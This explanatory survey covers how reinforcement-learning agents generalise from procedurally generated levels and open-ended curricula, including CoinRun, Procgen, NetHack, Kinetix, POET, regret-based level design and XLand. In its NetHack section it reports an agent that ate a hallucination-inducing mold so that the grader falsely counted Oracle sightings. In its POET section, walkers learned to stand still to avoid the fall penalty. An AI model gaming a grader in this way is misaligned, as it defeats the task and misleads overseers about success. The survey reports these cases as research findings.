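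Suppose an agent must guess what a new picture shows until it is right, and has good reason to think the picture is 64% likely to show a shirt and 36% likely to show a coat. If it always says "shirt", it has a 36% chance of never finishing. If it says "shirt" and then "coat", it makes only 0.36 mistakes on average. An agent that can't remember its previous answers should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. It then says "shirt" 57% of the time and makes 0.96 mistakes on average. So the best policy for new levels may need memory or randomness even when the best policy for the training levels needs neither. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can still fail badly, because an agent should experiment more when it is less sure.

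The best policy can even consist of actions that are second-best in every possible world. A robot that can't read the markings on its map should peek, even though a robot that could read them would do better to follow the map, whatever they mean. Training rarely teaches this kind of caution, because an agent that has memorised its levels is no longer uncertain about them.

Ghosh and colleagues then designed an algorithm that accounts for this uncertainty. It trains four policies on different random subsets of the training levels, penalises differences between them, and combines them so that any action to which at least one policy gives a high probability remains likely. They tested it on four video games from Procgen, a collection with procedurally generated levels. After training on 200 levels, the algorithm did better on new levels than a standard one in three games and about equally well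 in the fourth.

In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm got worse at new mazes as training went on, until it performed worse than the random policy it had started from. Using more computing power on the same 50 mazes would not have helped. But the new algorithm did not decline when trained on the same mazes, so the shortage of levels was not the only cause.

The formula holds only if the agent starts with sensible beliefs about which worlds are likely. In the experiments, the new levels also come from the same generator as the training levels, and the agent can't train further once it meets them. Within these limits, more levels help. With enough zoos, the robot would learn to read maps properly, but no number of zoos with maps would prepare it for a zoo without one.

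### How simple rules can teach a great deal

An environment with few rules can have a lot to teach. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people study the game all their lives. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same puzzle for chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters and contains a great deal of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

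Classical theory has trouble explaining where this knowledge came from. In algorithmic information theory, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm would produce AlphaZero's network, so by this measure the network contains hardly any information beyond them. Perfect chess also has a short program, called minimax, which works through every possible continuation, assuming both sides play their best moves. An agent with unlimited computing power could run minimax and learn nothing from experience. AlphaZero has too little computing power to do this, so it has to learn which positions are promising.

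Finzi and colleagues define information for learners with limited computing power. Take all the programs that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and pick the program P that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to write down what the program fails to predict. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term measures what looks random to that learner.

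Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses a row of 64 black or white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The researchers trained networks to predict what a row would look like 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the networks soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, the result looked random and the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving with more computing power and extracted far more structure than under either other rule.

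All three rules are the same length, so the length of an environment's rules is a poor guide to how much it can teach. The amount of detail in the observations is also a poor guide, since rule 30 produced plenty of detail that was useless to the networks.

Limited computing power can even increase what there is to learn. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks wrote out intermediate rows instead of predicting the final one directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, this became the better method, probably because the networks had learned the eight-bit rule and were applying it repeatedly. The amount of structure they needed to learn then dropped sharply. Networks with less computing power could not do this, so they had to learn about larger patterns and how these interact. No one has enough computing power to rely on applying the rules repeatedly in Go or chess, so AlphaZero,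 like the weaker networks, has to learn about larger patterns.

How much a network learns also depends on the task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with the moves placed either before or after the final position. Predicting the final position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while working out the moves from the final position is hard. Networks trained on the harder format extracted more structure. After some further training, they were also better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

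Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts from data, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee success at any particular new task. A learner can keep learning from Go forever and still learn only about Go, which is consistent with AlphaGo's narrowness. In equally large samples, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. The networks found no structure in over 99% of the images' information. This ranking fits the success of pretraining on text, but it doesn't show whether that success comes from the amount of structure in text or from its breadth.

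Finzi and colleagues proved a fairly modest result. If certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then there are kinds of data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. The larger epiplexity values are estimates from training runs, and two ways of estimating them often differ several-fold, though they mostly agree on which data have more. The theory also takes the data as given, while a reinforcement-trained agent has to produce its own. AlphaZero had a great advantage in producing useful data because its opponent was always exactly as good as it was, while a robot outside a locked office has no matched opponent to learn from.

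### The big world hypothesis

Even a small environment, such as Go, can contain more than an agent can learn. According to the *big world hypothesis*, this will always be true of the real world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the hypothesis to Javed and Sutton (2024), who hold that an agent is often vastly smaller than the world it has to make decisions in. They argue that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows, so faster computers may not close this gap. A trading program, for example, gets faster hardware at about the same time as its competitors do.

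If they are right, no agent can finish learning before people start to use it, so agents have to keep learning and decide what to forget. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024) that different networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that hypothesis holds, a learned simulator might eventually get close enough to reality for an agent to train in it and then work in the real world straight away. The success of large language models gives this some plausibility, but general knowledge of how the world works does not include new particulars, such as what is in this morning's post.

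*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by making the agent part of its environment. Its example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Mathematicians have shown that patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so in principle one of them could be an agent. The agent would occupy a finite part of an infinite grid, so it would always be smaller than its world, however large it was made. The theorem about world models doesn't cover this case because it assumes a finite environment that never changes.

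Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that any agent much smaller than its world does worse if it stops learning. This conclusion depends on the goal they give the agent, which is to behave in increasingly complex ways that are still predictable from its past experience. That goal requires continued learning, but others don't. A thermostat is also much smaller than the world, and it can keep a room at 20 degrees without learning anything. The hypothesis therefore matters most for agents with broad or changing tasks.

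Their experiment suggests that a big world is not enough. Ordinary deep networks had trouble continuing to learn, while simpler, linear ones learned more as they grew. The limit there was the learner, since the environment could always have supplied something new. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) also see a problem with the artificial environments in which researchers test continual learning. They argue that these environments change in unnatural ways and don't reflect how much larger the world is than the agent. An agent that can memorise its whole environment gets no practice at choosing what to forget.

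## Experiments with procedurally generated game levels

Researchers can find out whether an agent has learned a skill or memorised its environment by testing it on levels it has never seen. This takes more levels than people can draw by hand, so researchers write programs that make levels using random choices, a method called *procedural generation*.

A maze generator might start with a grid of closed cells and remove randomly chosen walls until every cell can be reached from every other. A starting number, called the seed, determines the random choices, so the same seed always produces the same maze. An experimenter can therefore train an agent on the mazes from seeds 1 to 500 and test it on mazes from other seeds. The two sets are equally hard on average, so the difference between the agent's scores on them, the *generalisation gap*, comes from its familiarity with the mazes it trained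 on.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built for this kind of test. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. The level generator picks one of three difficulties, then sets the number of sections, their length and height, and the number of obstacles in them.

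The researchers trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent got 256 million steps of practice. An agent with unlimited levels met about two million of them, nearly all only once, while an agent with 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times. The experiment used two kinds of network, a small one from earlier work on Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels that the agents solved:

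| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

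After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring this gap below two percentage points, and the smaller one needed 16,000.

Other games can require far more training levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nearby cells and had to remember the rest, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only at 128,000.

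### Why more levels suppress memorisation

A CoinRun level looks the same every time, so an agent can learn to recognise it from the background and the first few platforms, then repeat the jumps that worked before. Each additional level requires the agent to memorise another route, whereas a rule such as jumping just before a saw works in any level with saws. As the number of levels grows, the agent practises each route less often but still practises the rule just as much. When the number of levels is unlimited, the agent hardly ever meets the same one twice, so memorising a route almost never helps.

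In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to 16 games by building Procgen, which Ghosh and colleagues later used. They trained a separate agent for each game and each size of training set, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents memorised small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

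The researchers also ran an experiment in which the levels always came in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. An agent moved on to the next level only if it completed the current one, and it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers then shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

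Training on more levels can even improve an agent's score on those same levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. The CoinRun researchers think the score rose because easy levels teach skills that help with hard ones. For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked a level on which random play almost never earns a reward. Agents that trained only on that level still scored zero after 200 million steps. Variety can therefore help an agent get its first successes as well as prevent memorisation.

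### Larger networks and sharper images

The CoinRun table also shows that a better network and more levels work best together. With 100 levels, the choice of network made no difference on new levels. With 500, the deeper network did better than the small one did with 4,000. Even with unlimited levels, the small network did not get much above 90%. In Procgen, networks with two or four times the standard width learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small Atari network learned almost nothing.

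Agents trained on a fixed set of 200 levels still do much worse on new levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) scored agents on a scale where 0 is about as good as random play and 1 is close to the best possible. Most of their agents reached about 0.9 on the training levels. The best score on new levels was 0.674, against 0.527 for the best version of the standard IMPALA network. The agent that scored 0.674 used a network that averages its features over the whole image, and its input images were 112 pixels wide instead of the usual 64. Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects. Both agents trained on the same levels, so part of the gap that seemed to come from having too few levels was due to low resolution and a poorly suited network.

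More training on the same levels does not always help agents play new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play. In Heist, a game about finding keys to reach a gem, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels, while random play scored 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the 200 training levels to 6.94, about twice the random-play score, but did not improve the score on new levels. These training runs were short, and a different set-up might do better.

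Keshari also found that the same network can score well or badly depending on how its actions are chosen. In Miner, a digging game, agents scored five times as much as random play on new levels when they sampled actions according to their learned probabilities, but less than random play when they always took the most probable action. This fits the argument by Ghosh and colleagues that some randomness can help in unfamiliar levels.

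### One generator makes one family of levels

New CoinRun levels have the same controls, gravity and goal as the training levels. The experiments show that training on varied levels can lead an agent to learn the game instead of memorising routes, but they don't show that this skill transfers to other games. They give no reason to expect that an agent trained on a million CoinRun levels would be good at mazes.

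A large number of levels can also make a generator seem more varied than it is. In BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, the generator changes the backgrounds and when and where fish appear. Ten thousand levels that differ in these ways probably teach much the same thing. Similarly, the language models studied by He and colleagues gained very little from new content under unchanged rules. In an experiment by Justesen and colleagues, cited in the CoinRun study, success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had made the training levels.

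Even a perfect score on new levels may not show which goal an agent learned in training. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that ignored it and ran right would do as well as one that sought it.

These experiments therefore measure how many levels an agent needs to learn one game, a much narrower question than Ngo's. Later work uses generated worlds with longer games or a wider range of tasks.

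### Craftax

Craftax is a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. Each game has a new map. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a simpler version with one floor and 17 actions, compared with 43 in the full game.

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported in November 2025 that the best agent averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported in February 2026 that, to its researchers' knowledge, no trained agent had got beyond the first four floors. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), an agent attempted separate goals after a billion steps of training. It collected one piece of wood every time and nine pieces 90% of the time, but it got a sapphire or a ruby in only about 1% of attempts and almost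 never got two.

The agent probably reaches the gems too rarely to learn from them, since they come much later in the game than wood. A shortage of maps can't be the cause, because the generator can always make new ones.

### NetHack

NetHack is an old dungeon game with simple text graphics and a new dungeon in each game. *PRO-LONG* (2026) notes that a single game can take over 10,000 actions and that death is permanent. People often need years to win for the first time, even with online guides. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) says the full game is beyond reinforcement learning, but it relies on a 2020 paper, which is too old to show what current agents can do.

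Some of the difficulty has come from how researchers connected agents to the game. A NetHack character starves if it doesn't eat. In a common training set-up, the agent can choose to eat but often lacks the keys for selecting which food, and more training can't teach it to use keys it doesn't have. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) works around this by picking an item at random whenever the agent chooses to eat.

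Language models start with an advantage, since they have probably read a good deal about NetHack, but they can't have memorised a dungeon that the program has only just made. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, used this to test whether models improve with experience. The models' weights stayed fixed. After every ten games, each model reviewed what had happened and revised a collection of notes, strategies and small programs for its next games, which were always in new dungeons. The approximate average scores, published in October 2026, were:

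| Model | Rounds 0–2 | Rounds 36–40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

Of the six models, only Opus 5.5 improved reliably. All six had the same dungeons and the same opportunity to learn, so the differences must come from the models and the software around them. The study also included chess, Go and Hex, where improvement against the usual opponents generally carried over only partly to stronger ones.

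The new dungeons matter for this result. In *PRO-LONG*, an agent keeps a log while it plays the same dungeon five times, so it may do better simply because it has noted where the stairs are.

NetHack scores are an imperfect measure of skill. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Researchers therefore often use a second measure, which uses records of human games to estimate how often people who reached the agent's deepest floor and highest experience level went on to win.

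An agent can also score well on a single task without learning to do it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle. It was credited with success in an unprecedented 40% of attempts because it had learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance, and the grader counted a success whenever one next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

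### Kinetix

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried a much wider family of levels. Their generator builds two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the green shape may be part of a car, a walking robot, a lunar lander or a random contraption. The researchers trained agents on random levels for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 human-designed levels.

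The agents solved most of the small handmade levels and some of the medium ones without having trained on either. They improved slowly and unevenly on large levels. Many random levels are trivial or impossible, and the impossible ones seem to become more common as levels get larger. The researchers therefore trained each agent on levels that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

General training also helped with a level that an agent could not learn by training on it alone. In Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, reached it about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little extra training. Skills from other levels had given it the first successes that the agent trained only on Car-Ramp never had. This is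 stronger evidence that variety helps than a smaller gap in CoinRun, but it happened on only 2 of the 74 levels.

Transfer between Kinetix levels remains uneven. The single pretrained agent in *Vintix II* (2026) matched expert performance on most of its training tasks, but on new tasks it ranged from expert level with a robot arm to no better than random play with a lunar lander. *DeepPHY* (2025) found that the performance of image-reading language models of the time dropped steeply in Kinetix as the physics became more complex.

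Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Kinetix in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. With the original set-up, which ran 2,048 copies of the game at once, the agents stopped improving after less than 10 billion steps and then got worse. When the researchers ran over a million copies, the agents kept improving for up to a trillion steps, so the earlier plateau was not the limit of what agents could learn from the levels.

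With few copies, each policy update relied on too little experience, so the policy kept overshooting instead of settling on a better one. Running more copies gave each update more experience, which made the policy change more gradually. It also added variety to each update, because nearly every copy ran a different level. Searching through more levels without running more copies in training didn't prevent the plateau. Adding copies helped most with large scenes, while about 65,000 copies seemed to be enough for small ones.

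Computing power was therefore the tighter limit here, but only because the generator could supply enough varied levels to use it. The agents with more copies also did better on the handmade levels, but the results were much noisier. Those levels use the same parts, physics and goal as the random ones, so they don't test whether an agent could cope with a different kind of world.

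## Experiments with environments that keep generating new tasks

CoinRun's generator draws levels from the same distribution throughout training, so an agent that has mastered the game learns almost nothing from playing more levels. Some researchers have therefore tried to build processes that keep producing tasks an agent can still learn from, hoping that the agent will keep improving for as long as the process runs.

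### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a series of things, such as levels, game strategies or aircraft designs. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after studying the first t items, and let E stand for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

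Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose someone studies only the first 100 levels. Novelty means that however badly they predict level 200, they will predict some later level even worse. Learnability means that they would have predicted level 200 better if they had studied the first 150 levels.

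A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once an observer has learned that the static is random, no later frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer sees new things, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

The definition also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from it, or for an alien who knows so much about aircraft that nothing in it is new.

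Both conditions must hold at all future times, so no experiment can show that a system meets them. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a given time, which researchers can try to measure.

### The case that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, since by definition it can do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Its solutions would keep surprising people, who would have to be able to learn from them for the system to be useful and safe.

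Hughes and colleagues also argue that training on a fixed collection of text won't produce such a system, because an observer who learns the collection will eventually stop finding it new. They accept that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, since any superhuman AI will have trained on a finite amount of data by the time it exists, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. What counts as new depends on what the system has already produced, and people seldom keep full records of how they made their discoveries. Hughes and colleagues think it would be faster for an AI to make guesses, test them and build on the results, as scientists do.

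This is a good argument for letting AI systems gather their own evidence, but it doesn't quite show that open-endedness is essential. A system could surpass every human at every task and then stop improving. The argument also doesn't require an automatic source of tasks, since AI companies can pay people to make new ones.

### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that creates obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls.

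POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and builds up a population of 20 courses, each with its own walker. It repeats three steps:

1. It copies courses on which the walker already scores at least 200 and changes the copies at random, for example by making the stumps a little higher. It throws out new courses on which the inherited walker scores below 50 or above 300, and gives priority to those least like earlier courses.
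2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries the walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another one does better there.

The swaps in the third step can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat ground, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. The crouching walker reached only 309 when the researchers trained it for just as long without swaps.

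Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on some courses that POET had solved, meaning that a walker had reached the end with a score of at least 230. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged hills and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A gradual curriculum from flat ground to the chosen course often worked for the easier courses but failed on the harder ones. POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category when the researchers turned off the swaps.

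The comparison favours POET, because it includes only courses that POET had solved, and POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. The gradual curriculum also had only as many training steps as POET had spent on the course and its direct ancestors, not counting the steps POET spent on all the other courses. Turning off the swaps is a fairer test, and it suggests that a walker may need to practise on other courses before it can learn anything from a hard one. If the same is true of general intelligence, the right final environment would not be enough.

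### When the generator runs out

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measured the original's progress by counting new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET later solved. The count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because the system was running out of new kinds of course.

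The enhanced version uses a small neural network to calculate the height of the ground at each point. The network can grow more complex over time, so in principle it can produce any landscape. New courses were still appearing when the runs ended after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

Enhanced POET also has a better way to tell a new challenge from a trivial variation. The original system compared the numbers that described the courses, so a slightly higher stump counted as slightly new. The enhanced system ranks all its walkers on each course and counts a course as new only if it changes their order. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps.

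Progress slowed somewhat after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. Wang and colleagues expect that even this version would eventually stop, once it had used up the landscapes the walker can physically cross.

### Choosing levels by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points make sense only for its walking game. A more general way to choose levels is by regret, the gap between the highest reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets.

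Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to generate mazes. Blocks in random positions rarely form corridors, so random generation makes mazes that are too simple. If a level-building network earns reward whenever the agent fails, it learns to wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, avoids both problems by training a builder, a learner and a rival. The builder places the start, the goal and the blocks. The other two each try the maze several times, and PAIRED estimates

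regret ≈ best reward of the rival − average reward of the learner

The maze builder and the rival agent get more reward when the rival outscores the learner by a wider margin, while the learner gets more when the margin is narrower. If a maze is impossible, both agents score zero and the builder gets no reward. Agents score higher for solving a maze quickly, so the builder does best with the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the learner can't. As the learner improves, the builder has to make harder mazes.

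Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's learners solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Learners trained on random mazes solved neither, and those trained against a hostile builder solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the harder maze.

### How regret finds a rare kind of level

Suppose the parcel goes to the last room on the left in 99% of the delivery robot's training buildings, and to some other room in the rest. One policy always drives to the end of the corridor. Another reads the door numbers but misreads them 2% of the time. A perfect robot would earn a reward of 1 in every building.

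| Policy | Reward in usual buildings | Reward in rare buildings | Average reward | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Read the numbers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training for average reward favours driving to the end, even though it fails in every rare building. A builder that looks for high regret will pick those rare buildings. Once they make up more than 2% of training, reading the numbers earns more reward on average than driving to the end. If some buildings had a bricked-up room that no robot could reach, regret in those buildings would be zero, so the builder would leave them out.

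In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this and propose minimizing worst-case regret as a remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and training gets within ε of the best possible average reward, the agent may still fail in a kind of level that makes up a share ε or less of training. But if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will average within ε of the best possible reward on any later mixture of levels. This assumes that the agent can see everything about the level it is in, that the generator can make the levels in question, and that the reward in them is correct.

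### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's builder is hard to train, because it has to place a whole maze before it finds out how well it did. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, did without a builder. They took levels from an ordinary random generator and chose which ones the agent should play again. As it plays, the agent predicts how much reward is still to come, and each level's score is the average size of the errors in these predictions. Large errors suggest that the agent is at the limit of its abilities. The chance of replaying a level is

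P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

where P_score favours levels with high scores, P_stale favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance between them. The second term matters because old scores go out of date as the agent improves.

The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Replay significantly improved performance on new levels in 10 of the 16 games. The standard agents had the same 200 levels and the same number of steps, so the gain came from how often the agents practised each level.

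Replay can only choose among levels that the generator makes. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small changes to levels with high estimated regret and keeps the results if their regret is also high. It started with empty rooms and gradually turned them into mazes. The researchers then tested the agents on much larger mazes, 51 squares on each side. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of these, compared with 25% for replay, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in mazes of any size as long as all the walls connect.

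ACCEL also created walking courses about as hard as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps, so making hard courses doesn't require as much computation as POET used. But POET trains a specialist for each course, while ACCEL trains one walker for all of them. ACCEL's walker solved 12% of new courses in the hardest category, compared with 1% for replay, and it rarely solved courses modelled on POET's hardest ones.

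### When estimates of regret are wrong

Exact regret depends on the best achievable reward, which researchers usually don't know. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates of it in a game where a robot uses distance sensors to find its way around obstacles. They compared the estimates with the robot's success rate on 2,500 levels. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the robot could solve only sometimes, and both often gave priority to levels it had already mastered. In a version with several robots, the regret-based methods did no better than random levels. The researchers suspect that the robots saw too little of their surroundings to predict their rewards well.

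Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The score is 0.25 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. Their method regularly tries the agent on thousands of random levels and takes about half of its training levels from those with the highest scores. In the single-robot game, all the methods did about equally well on average, but theirs did better on the levels agents found hardest.

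The researchers also trained a robot using almost exact regret, after removing all impossible levels. It did about as well as the one trained with the new score, so the problem was with the estimates of regret, not with regret itself.

The simpler score is zero both for tasks the agent always completes and for tasks it always fails. Suppose a delivery robot always drives to the end of the corridor, which succeeds in every usual building and fails in every rare one. Selecting tasks by this score would not favor the rare buildings, while selecting by exact regret would pick them immediately. But exact regret would also keep favoring the locked office that a beginner has almost no chance of reaching. A good curriculum has to find what the agent hasn't learned and also give it a way to learn it, and neither score does both.

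Better estimates of regret may help with larger environments. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and that this problem worsens as environments grow. They introduced a new estimate and gave the level builder more frequent feedback. Together, these changes consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in large environments.

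### Opponents as a curriculum

An agent that plays against itself, as AlphaZero did, keeps winning about half its games, the win rate at which p(1 − p) is highest. Self-play has also produced programs at or above human level in shogi, Stratego, Diplomacy and several other games.

Hughes and colleagues regard AlphaGo as open-ended from a human point of view. During training it kept finding strategies that experts would not have predicted, and people could improve their results against it by studying its play.

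An agent can keep learning to beat its latest version without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, it would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To avoid such cycles, an agent can train against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did.

Self-play also leaves the rules unchanged. In their first paper on POET, Wang and colleagues argued that competing at Go would never produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, and that the environment and the reward therefore have to change too.

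### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand project varied the game as well as the level. DeepMind published its first work on XLand in 2021, followed in 2023 by AdA, an agent trained in a successor called XLand2. According to Hughes and colleagues, XLand2 had 25 billion possible tasks, made by combining different three-dimensional worlds with different games. A form of level replay selected AdA's training tasks.

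AdA gradually learned to solve more of the tasks that DeepMind had kept out of training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. It adapted to new tasks about as well as people did. It transferred what it learned much more broadly than the CoinRun agents did, although the new tasks still came from XLand2.

AdA's gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited variety of tasks and the size of AdA's neural network, since a larger network and more tasks each helped the agent generalise. They think that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended. The count of 25 billion tasks therefore overstates how much there was to learn, as the count of ten thousand levels does for BigFish.

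Other researchers have since built XLand-Minigrid, which uses simple grids instead of three-dimensional worlds. Rutherford and colleagues found that choosing tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task, worked better there than either replay or random choice. Other work trains networks to generate playable video worlds, whose accuracy is a separate problem.

### Language models that write environments

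An ordinary generator can vary only what its programmers thought of varying, while a language model can write new code. The language model has also learned from human text what people tend to find interesting, which may help it avoid trivial variations. In Voyager, an early system of this kind, a language model set itself tasks in Minecraft and kept a library of skills that worked, but its weights never changed. OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, uses language models to choose interesting tasks and write the code for them.

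*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applied the idea to Craftax, a survival game in which agents rarely get far enough to learn the later stages. Its system, DiCode, has a language model write altered versions of the game as stepping stones to the full one. Agents trained this way earned 17% more reward on average than those using the best alternative method. They also won some late-game fights, which agents using earlier methods had never done.

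This is good evidence that a language model can help an agent get its first successes, since Craftax already had an unlimited supply of maps. It is weaker evidence of open-endedness, because the aim was to get better at one existing game and the 17% improvement is modest.

Environments written in code can have almost any set of rules, but someone still has to make sure that the program works and scores attempts correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues, these environments are easier to control and check than learned simulators, which may cover a wider range of situations. They also distinguish between environments and tasks. By that distinction, a system called AutoEnv creates new environments, while another, Infinite Web, only adds tasks.

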